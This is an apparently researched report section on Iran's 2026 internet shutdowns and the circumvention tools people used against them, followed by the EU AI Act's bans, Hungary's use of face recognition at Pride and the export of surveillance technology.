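Researchers therefore combine several measurements. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA, uses the announcements, test messages that devices in Iran normally answer, and the stray traffic that connected devices send by accident. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, can also see how much of it comes from Iran.

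Any one of these can mislead. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also used daily scans of the whole internet to count the Iranian machines visible from abroad. After each shutdown in 2026, the count rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, an apparent gain of more than two million machines. When the researchers sent their own queries, they got replies even from addresses that no machine can have, because equipment at the gateway was fabricating the replies.

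All these methods measure Iran's connection to the rest of the world. To test the domestic network, someone would have to run measurements inside the country, and IODA warns that the authorities would regard this as sedition.

### The shutdowns of 2026

Protests over the cost of living began on 28 December 2025. On 8 January internet traffic began to collapse at about 8 p.m. in Tehran and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally escape filtering, which suggests they acted in a hurry. By 24 January the number of visible machines had fallen from about 935,000 to 19,000.

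The end of this shutdown is harder to date. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) puts the total blackout at ten days, because some access returned on 18 January. Cloudflare (2026) saw almost no traffic until 21 January and no lasting recovery until 27 January.

Even then, traffic was only about a quarter of its earlier level. Iran had previously blocked a long list of sites and services, but now it mostly let through only those it had approved, including Google search, Gmail, ChatGPT and PlayStation.

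The second shutdown began on 28 February, the day of the first American and Israeli strikes, and internet traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of normal. On 26 May it recovered to 40 per cent of the year's peak. More than nine in ten web requests that day came from Tehran, so access had not yet returned to most of the country.

| Shutdown | Dates | What the state cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-price protests | 16 to 21 November 2019 | Nearly all foreign connections |
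| Protests after Amini's death | About two weeks of nights in autumn 2022 | Mobile networks, for about 100 hours in total |
| War with Israel | Several days in June 2025 | About 90 per cent of international traffic at the peak |
| Cost-of-living protests | 8 to about 27 January 2026 | Nearly all foreign connections, and at first domestic ones too |
| War with the United States and Israel | 28 February to 26 May 2026 | Nearly all foreign connections |

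The foreign minister said the January cut followed "terrorist operations" directed from abroad, according to Reuters. A government at war has reason to fear spies and hackers, but this one also granted exemptions. A pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce gave businesspeople access if they proved their identity in person and signed a pledge not to "misuse" it. Alimardani's *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (2026) reports that the government also offered connections to people who would spread its message. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) concludes that the authorities want to turn access to the global internet from a public right into a privilege.

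Restrictions continued after May. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in June users still found Instagram and TikTok very hard to reach, even with circumvention tools. In October, according to Radio Farda (2026), a government spokesperson said officials were deliberately slowing the internet because of the war and the threat of cyberattacks.

### Private networks and encrypted messages

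A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a phone's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad. The Iranian network operator cannot see which sites the person visits but may be able to tell that they are using a VPN. Whoever runs the server may see much more. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collects posts in which some Iranians accuse people close to the government of selling VPNs and using them for surveillance. Even an honest seller's records may identify customers who paid by bank card.

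Users of other tools have to trust different parties. Tor passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, which makes it hard for any one observer to learn both who is making a request and what they are requesting. Psiphon runs its own servers and switches between connection methods when censors block one.

Nobody knows exactly how many Iranians use such tools. Two posts in the Digital Impact Lab's collection give figures of 75 and 83 per cent without a source. The number is probably large, given that a vice-president said in August that the public did not know where 12 trillion tomans (about 54.5 million dollars) of VPN revenue had gone.

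The state banned VPNs in February 2024 and told people to reach foreign platforms through approved domestic services, which it could monitor. Many people ignored the ban, and during the June 2025 shutdown, circumvention tools helped millions keep some access. *Peer support during Iran's internet shutdown and the limits of satellite internet* (2026) reports on a survey about that month. Four in ten respondents had learned about the tools from friends or family, and about three-quarters of those who knew of any had helped somebody else. The survey missed people who never got online, so its results don't cover the whole population. They suggest that the tools spread largely between people who trust each other, which is hard for a state to block, though it can frighten people out of helping.

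Trust did not help during the January 2026 blackout. Aceto and colleagues found that no tool relying on an ordinary internet connection could work. A tool can disguise its traffic as something harmless if censors block only what they recognise as forbidden, but it has very little to imitate when they allow almost nothing through.

Encrypted messaging gives only partial protection. An app such as WhatsApp scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so neither the network operator nor WhatsApp can read it in transit. But WhatsApp can still see which accounts are in contact, and encryption does not protect the messages on a phone once police have forced its owner to unlock it.

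WhatsApp generally worked in Iran before the January shutdown, but Aceto and colleagues report that volunteers' tests showed it was completely blocked afterwards. Officials want people to use Iranian apps, and the UN investigators cite a credible report that one of them, Bale, monitored its users. The state may not need to break WhatsApp's encryption if it can push people onto an app whose messages it can read.

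### Messages from phone to phone

Some messaging apps work without the internet. Bitchat and Noghteha, an Iranian version of it, use Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects a phone to wireless headphones. Nearby phones pass a message from one to the next until it reaches the recipient. A message can cross a crowded square quickly, but it may wait for hours if nobody with the app is walking in the right direction, and it cannot reach another country this way.

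People downloaded Noghteha more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January, a small number for a country of 90 million. Most of that period came after the shutdown began, so many of the downloads may have been by people who acted just before it or who were outside Iran. The download count also does not show whether anybody used the app to send a message.

The apps avoid the state's gateway, but they may not be safe. Security researchers had found serious flaws in Bitchat in July 2025. Noghteha's makers keep its code secret, so users cannot check what it does with their messages. Neither app had passed an independent security audit. Nearby equipment can also detect the radio signal from any phone that uses Bluetooth. There is no good evidence of how Iran responded to these apps, but a government team in Uganda said, without giving technical details, that it had blocked Bitchat there before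 the January election.

### Smuggled satellite terminals

Starlink, run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects a small dish to satellites in low orbit, which relay the traffic to the internet outside Iran and so bypass the gateway. Activists and others have smuggled in about 50,000 terminals since the protests of 2022, though some estimates exceed 100,000. With 50,000 terminals, if each served ten people, Starlink would have reached about 0.6 per cent of the population. "It's not a solution for 90 million people", Mahsa Alimardani, a specialist in digital repression, said in The Independent's *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites*.

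The dish also exposes its owner, because neighbours or a drone may see it and it sends out radio signals. Using or possessing one carries a sentence of six months to two years, and people who import and distribute them face up to five years, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report. A user also charged with espionage can face the death penalty.

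Iran's authorities also disrupted Starlink by broadcasting false GPS signals and radio noise. Starlink terminals use GPS to work out where they are and find the satellites, as Tech Policy Press explains. In some areas up to 80 per cent of the data was lost. Elsewhere the service worked normally, probably because a jammer covers only a limited area.

Finding the terminals was slower. By late March police had seized 139 devices and arrested 46 people for selling them, according to Arab News' *Iran declares Starlink ‘legitimate target’ as internet blackout enters second month*. The seized devices were fewer than three in every 1,000 of the estimated terminals. In the city of Yazd police also blocked 61 users' bank accounts, an easier punishment to impose because it needs no raid. Leaked documents described by Bloomberg (2026) show further operations to locate the devices, but experts thought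 these had not fully succeeded.

Videos that Iranians sent out by Starlink in January show that the operation against the service that month was not a complete success. InternetUA (2026) reports that the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Centre, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, claimed in October that it was.

### What the connections changed

By 15 January the crackdown had killed more than 2,600 people, according to Michigan Public (2026). Much of what the world saw of it came through the few people with satellite connections. The Levant Files' *Darkness and Defiance* (2026) describes a France 24 investigation that combined witness accounts with leaked footage, smuggled video from Tehran's Kahrizak morgue and satellite pictures of newly dug mass graves. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) reports that the UN investigators are also examining the crackdown.

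There is much less evidence that these connections changed events inside Iran. In Kuran's theory, people join a protest when they see that enough others already have. A Starlink terminal mainly connected its owner to people abroad. Foreign Persian-language television could broadcast the footage back to viewers in Iran, but it could not help neighbours agree where to meet the next day.

One user quoted by the Digital Impact Lab argued that the protests lost momentum because no alternative network was ready. That may be right, but the state cut the internet while its forces were shooting people, and either could have driven protesters off the streets. The shutdown did not stop the protests immediately, since they intensified on both 8 and 9 January.

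The scarcity of footage also made it easier to doubt. If a hundred people film the same street, their videos support one another. During a blackout there may be a single clip from an anonymous sender, and nobody can phone the neighbourhood to check it. Once people know that AI can invent a convincing video, a dishonest official can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

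Sympathisers can add to the problem by accident. If somebody abroad uses AI to sharpen a blurred picture of a wounded protester and the software adds a sixth finger, officials can point to the finger and call the shooting a fabrication. It is unclear how much AI-made images discredited real evidence from Iran. Officials could also call the protests a foreign-backed coup, a simpler defence because it did not require them to dispute any picture.

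Combining different kinds of evidence, as France 24 did, is a fairly good answer to claims that the evidence is fake. Someone who dismisses the morgue video still has to explain the graves, which appear in pictures from a separate source.

### One company's satellites

Starlink takes the decision about who may connect away from the Iranian government but gives much of it to SpaceX. On 11 January President Trump promised to talk to Musk about restoring Iran's internet, and two days later Bloomberg reported that Starlink was free there. Iranians had no say in this and could not have appealed if Musk had refused. Aceto and colleagues cite Ukraine, where Reuters found that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown as Ukrainian troops were retaking territory.

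Iran's state broadcaster makes a similar objection. Press TV's *Starlink* (2026) calls the service a chokepoint and cites Israel's admission that it smuggled terminals into Iran. The complaint is hard to take seriously from a government that cut off its own population for 88 days. But Israel's involvement does endanger ordinary users, because it makes it easier to charge them with spying. SpaceX also does not fully control who benefits from Starlink. The United States says Iran itself used the service in attacks on American forces, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.gr (2026).

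Governments can also put pressure on the operator. Since 2023 Iran has used the UN's telecommunications agency to press the United States and Norway, which is involved in Starlink's regulatory filings, to stop the transmissions. Neither has done so, but a government friendlier to Iran might. A newer Starlink service that connects directly to ordinary phones would remove the need for a visible dish, but it would also make many more people dependent on the same company.

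How much this matters depends on what other connections people have. Somebody with both a dish and an ordinary connection loses access only if both fail, so for that person Starlink does spread power, but somebody with only a dish depends on SpaceX instead of the state. *Peer support during Iran's internet shutdown and the limits of satellite internet* summarises an argument by two human rights researchers, who conclude that satellites can only supplement other connections.

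Officials in Tehran nevertheless take wider use of Starlink seriously. On 30 September the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if it spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. The Digital Impact Lab thinks he was trying to discourage buyers, since a power cut would also stop hospitals, banks and government offices, while terminals with batteries might keep working.

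## The European Union's bans and the export of surveillance technology

The European Union has tried to forbid some kinds of tracking before they become routine. Article 5 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices in all 27 member countries. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They do not stop European companies from selling the same technology outside the EU, though separate, older export controls cover some of those sales.

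### What Article 5 bans

The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. Neither may use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone a flat because software had marked them down for rude posts about a football club, but a bank could still refuse a loan because of unpaid debts.

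The Act also forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Many of the habits that the Xinjiang platform treats as suspicious, such as seldom using the front door, would probably not be enough to justify a prediction under this rule. But the word "solely" leaves a loophole. Software may support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and a police force could argue that it had one such fact about almost anyone it disliked.

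The European Union bans anyone from using AI to build a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, as the American company Clearview AI did with billions of photographs. The ban protects people from private collectors more than from their own government, which usually already has a photograph of nearly every adult.

The ban on live face recognition is the most important one for protesters. Police may not scan faces in public places and compare them with a database fast enough to act while the people are still there. *Article 5* allows exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and for finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before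 its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours.

The list of serious crimes includes murder, armed robbery and terrorism. A government could try to use the exception against protest organisers by calling them terrorists, and it would then be up to the judge to refuse.

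The Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" prevents a police force from escaping the ban by calling ordinary crowd control national security. But outsiders would find it very hard to check what an intelligence service did with the same cameras.

### Fines and the 2026 amendments

A company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its annual turnover, according to the compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a police force might pay nothing.

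In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI that makes realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains.

The amendments kept the earlier bans but postponed other parts of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for "high-risk" uses, a category that includes much police software. The postponed rules include limits on searching recorded footage after an event, which generally require approval from a judge or similar authority. These limits have an exception for first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts linked to an offence. The Act therefore restricts the use of facial recognition on marchers during a march much more tightly than a search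 of the footage the next morning.

### Hungary's Pride rule

ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) records that in February 2025 the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said the organisers of Budapest Pride "should not bother" preparing that year's parade. On 18 March parliament passed a law that effectively banned Pride marches and made attending one a petty offence. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about 500 euros, according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*.

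According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, the same law let the police use face recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for infractions that carried a jail term.

Simon, Iwańska and colleagues worked out from the legislation how the system would operate (*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Police film the march and send a still picture of a face to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Its software compares the face with those on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns codes for the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of the five, if any, is the person in the picture. If the software always returns five matches, it will return five Hungarians even for a foreign visitor who is not in the register.

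Whether this is legal depends mostly on timing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a search counts as live unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. Simon and colleagues believed that police could connect to the institute's system directly from a demonstration, and had asked the police to confirm it. The ban concerns criminal offences, so they also had to show that it covers petty ones. They argue that it does, because EU judges consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and a government could otherwise avoid the ban by renaming crimes. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, also considered such use unlawful, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

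The argument is convincing for searches during the march, since none of the exceptions comes close to covering a peaceful parade. It is much weaker for searches the next day, and a government that only wants to fine people can wait until then. If the police had clear pictures of 100,000 marchers and an officer took one minute to choose among the five matches for each, fifty officers could finish in a little over four working days.

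A later search might still have violated human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, partly because police had apparently used face recognition to identify him from pictures posted online. Hungary, unlike Russia, is still bound by that court, but Glukhin waited almost four years for his judgment.

### Who could have enforced the ban?

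Simon and colleagues asked the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to request information from Hungary. The office could do so, but it was not responsible for overseeing the Hungarian police. The Act leaves oversight of police biometrics mainly to national authorities, which in Hungary would have had to act against their own government's policy. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole authority over some systems, chiefly those that companies build on their own general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms, but not over police face matching like Hungary's.

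The ban already applied when the march took place on 28 June 2025, but the Act's provisions on fines took effect five weeks later, and countries had until then to name their enforcement authorities. A marcher could have gone to a Hungarian court, and the Commission could have sued Hungary at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission had already sued over Hungary's 2021 "child protection" law, which restricted the portrayal of homosexuality, but the judgment came in April 2026, almost five years after parliament passed the law.

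### The march and the rule since then

More than 100,000 people defied the ban, according to the Washington Blade (2025). The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. Many had probably come to protest against Orbán as much as to support Pride. The police let the march go ahead and said in July that they would not pursue people for attending. There is no public evidence that they fined any marchers based on a face match.

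A large crowd gave less protection to organisers and to people in smaller towns. Prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, who had declared the march a city event. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that the government also threatened to prosecute anyone who joined a Pride event in the city of Pécs.

Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. In June prosecutors dropped the charges in the Pride cases, according to Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026). The police allowed that month's Pride march although the law banning it was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026), suspected that the police had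 banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and allowed this one because the government had changed.

On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). This probably removes most of the legal basis for banning Pride, because the assembly law defined forbidden marches by referring to those provisions. The power to use face recognition for every infraction is in a separate law, which reports of the October vote do not mention. In June, Kárpáti's *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok* relayed a warning from EUobserver that the rules allowing biometric surveillance remained in force. Unless parliament has since repealed them, a later government could use them against a different kind of march.

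### Six systems under different governments

Hungary's case fits the finding of Sania and colleagues that pooled data, legal gaps and weak human oversight occur in democracies and autocracies alike. One of the six systems they examine is the live face recognition vans that thirteen British police forces use. Britain has no specific law on the technology, only a patchwork of recommendations. University of Essex evaluators of London's trials noted that operators had wide freedom to decide when using it was proportionate, and that procedures varied between deployments. Britain has left the EU, so Article 5 does not bind its police. Under that article, police could use such vans to look for a suspected murderer but not for a shoplifter, and only with approval from a judge or an independent authority.

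In the United States, the main problem is scattered responsibility. Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities and links them to national police databases, which are often out of date. Businesses and homeowners' associations buy many of the cameras and own the recordings. Police must enter a reason for each search, but investigators found many reasons too vague to check. Sania and colleagues cite a Texas officer who searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Federal agencies have also got round state laws on the data through informal sharing with local officials.

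Article 5's ban on live recognition would not apply here or to a system like Iran's Nazer app, because a number plate is not a biometric feature.

Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets, is a stark example of ignored oversight. The Israeli army says that analysts check every target against international law. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

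Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, so their study cannot show that a system is equally dangerous under every government. Their own evidence suggests that the danger differs. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and performed worse than the existing method. The city abandoned it, and it is the only one of the six systems that its operators have formally abandoned. Officials could cite published test results for that decision, but no such results are public for the Xinjiang platform.

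### Who buys surveillance AI

Many governments import this technology because they cannot build it. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, counts 201 deals by Chinese companies to export face recognition and 128 by American companies.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in imports of American AI or of China's other advanced technologies. If lower prices or closer diplomatic ties explained the difference, these countries should have favoured the other Chinese technologies too. They also imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, much as police inside China bought more after protests.

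These imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology did not necessarily cause the decline, since a ruler who has decided to crack down may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. A count of deals also gives little indication of their size and leaves out secret contracts.

### The Geedge files

In September 2025 journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering equipment. One of its founders, Fang Binxing, is often called the father of China's "Great Firewall". *The Internet Coup* (2025), by the research group InterSecLab, identifies customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

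Geedge's main product sits in the data centres of internet providers, where customers' traffic passes through it. It can read only unencrypted traffic, but it can often recognise the encrypted traffic of a virtual private network from how the connection starts and the size and timing of the packets, and then block or slow it. Another program lets officials without technical training search the records, for example to find who used a particular service in a particular area.

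The files on Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, describe equipment in 26 data centres monitoring up to 81 million connections at once. Myanmar has fewer than 60 million people, but one phone can open dozens of connections, so the system did not necessarily cover everybody.

Much of this is ordinary network engineering, with machine learning helping to classify disguised traffic, but it matters for AI because a government that can block foreign services can also decide which chatbots its citizens use. The leak is better evidence than a sales brochure because it includes source code and support requests that customers sent to engineers. It does not show how many people those customers arrested as a result of using the technology.

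### How export controls work, and why they leak

The EU's current export rules date from 2021. A company needs a licence to export listed items, which include some spyware, equipment for intercepting mobile phones and certain internet monitoring systems. It may also need one for an unlisted surveillance product if its national authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company discovers such a risk itself, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

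For unlisted products, the rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover a face recognition camera in plain view on a lamp post. Under the Commission's 2024 guidance, face recognition may sometimes qualify, but exporters are left to judge each case. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to Shanghai's police. The sale needed no EU licence under the older rules, which were even looser.

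The United States controls some products by type and also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or technology without a licence. In October 2019 it listed Xinjiang's police along with Hikvision, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. The restriction can extend to goods made elsewhere if they contain enough American parts or depend on certain American technology. But it covers only what a listed company buys, so Hikvision can still export cameras to any country that allows them. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, which helped to build Shanghai's court software, had rented access to advanced Nvidia chips that it could not buy, an arrangement that did not involve moving any chips across a border.

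In Pakistan, Western products reached a censor even though the main contractor was Chinese. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International found that the country's Geedge firewall also used equipment from the American company Niagara Networks and software from France's Thales. A separate phone-tapping system, which Amnesty estimated could monitor at least four million phones at once, used technology from the German company Utimaco, supplied through a firm in the United Arab Emirates. Niagara replied that it obeyed American export rules and did not know who its end users were. Both claims may well be true. Its devices copy and combine network traffic, which any large telephone company needs to do, so a licensing officer who sees only the device cannot easily tell whether it will be used for censorship or for running a phone network.

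Export controls can still change a company's behaviour. In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine, a Canadian-founded maker of network equipment, on the Entity List for helping Egypt to censor the web and monitor people. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of non-democratic countries, and the United States removed it from the list that October. The company evidently preferred losing those customers to losing its American suppliers.

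The loss hurt the customers less, because they could find other suppliers. The Pentagon did so when Anthropic refused its terms, and Pakistan, whose earlier firewall had used Sandvine's products, had already turned to Geedge in 2023. According to the leaked files, Geedge's engineers reused some of the machines Sandvine had left behind. An export ban doesn't remove equipment that a country already owns. It can cut off repairs and software updates, but only if no other company is willing to provide them. Updates matter a good deal for a firewall because the tools it has to block keep changing.
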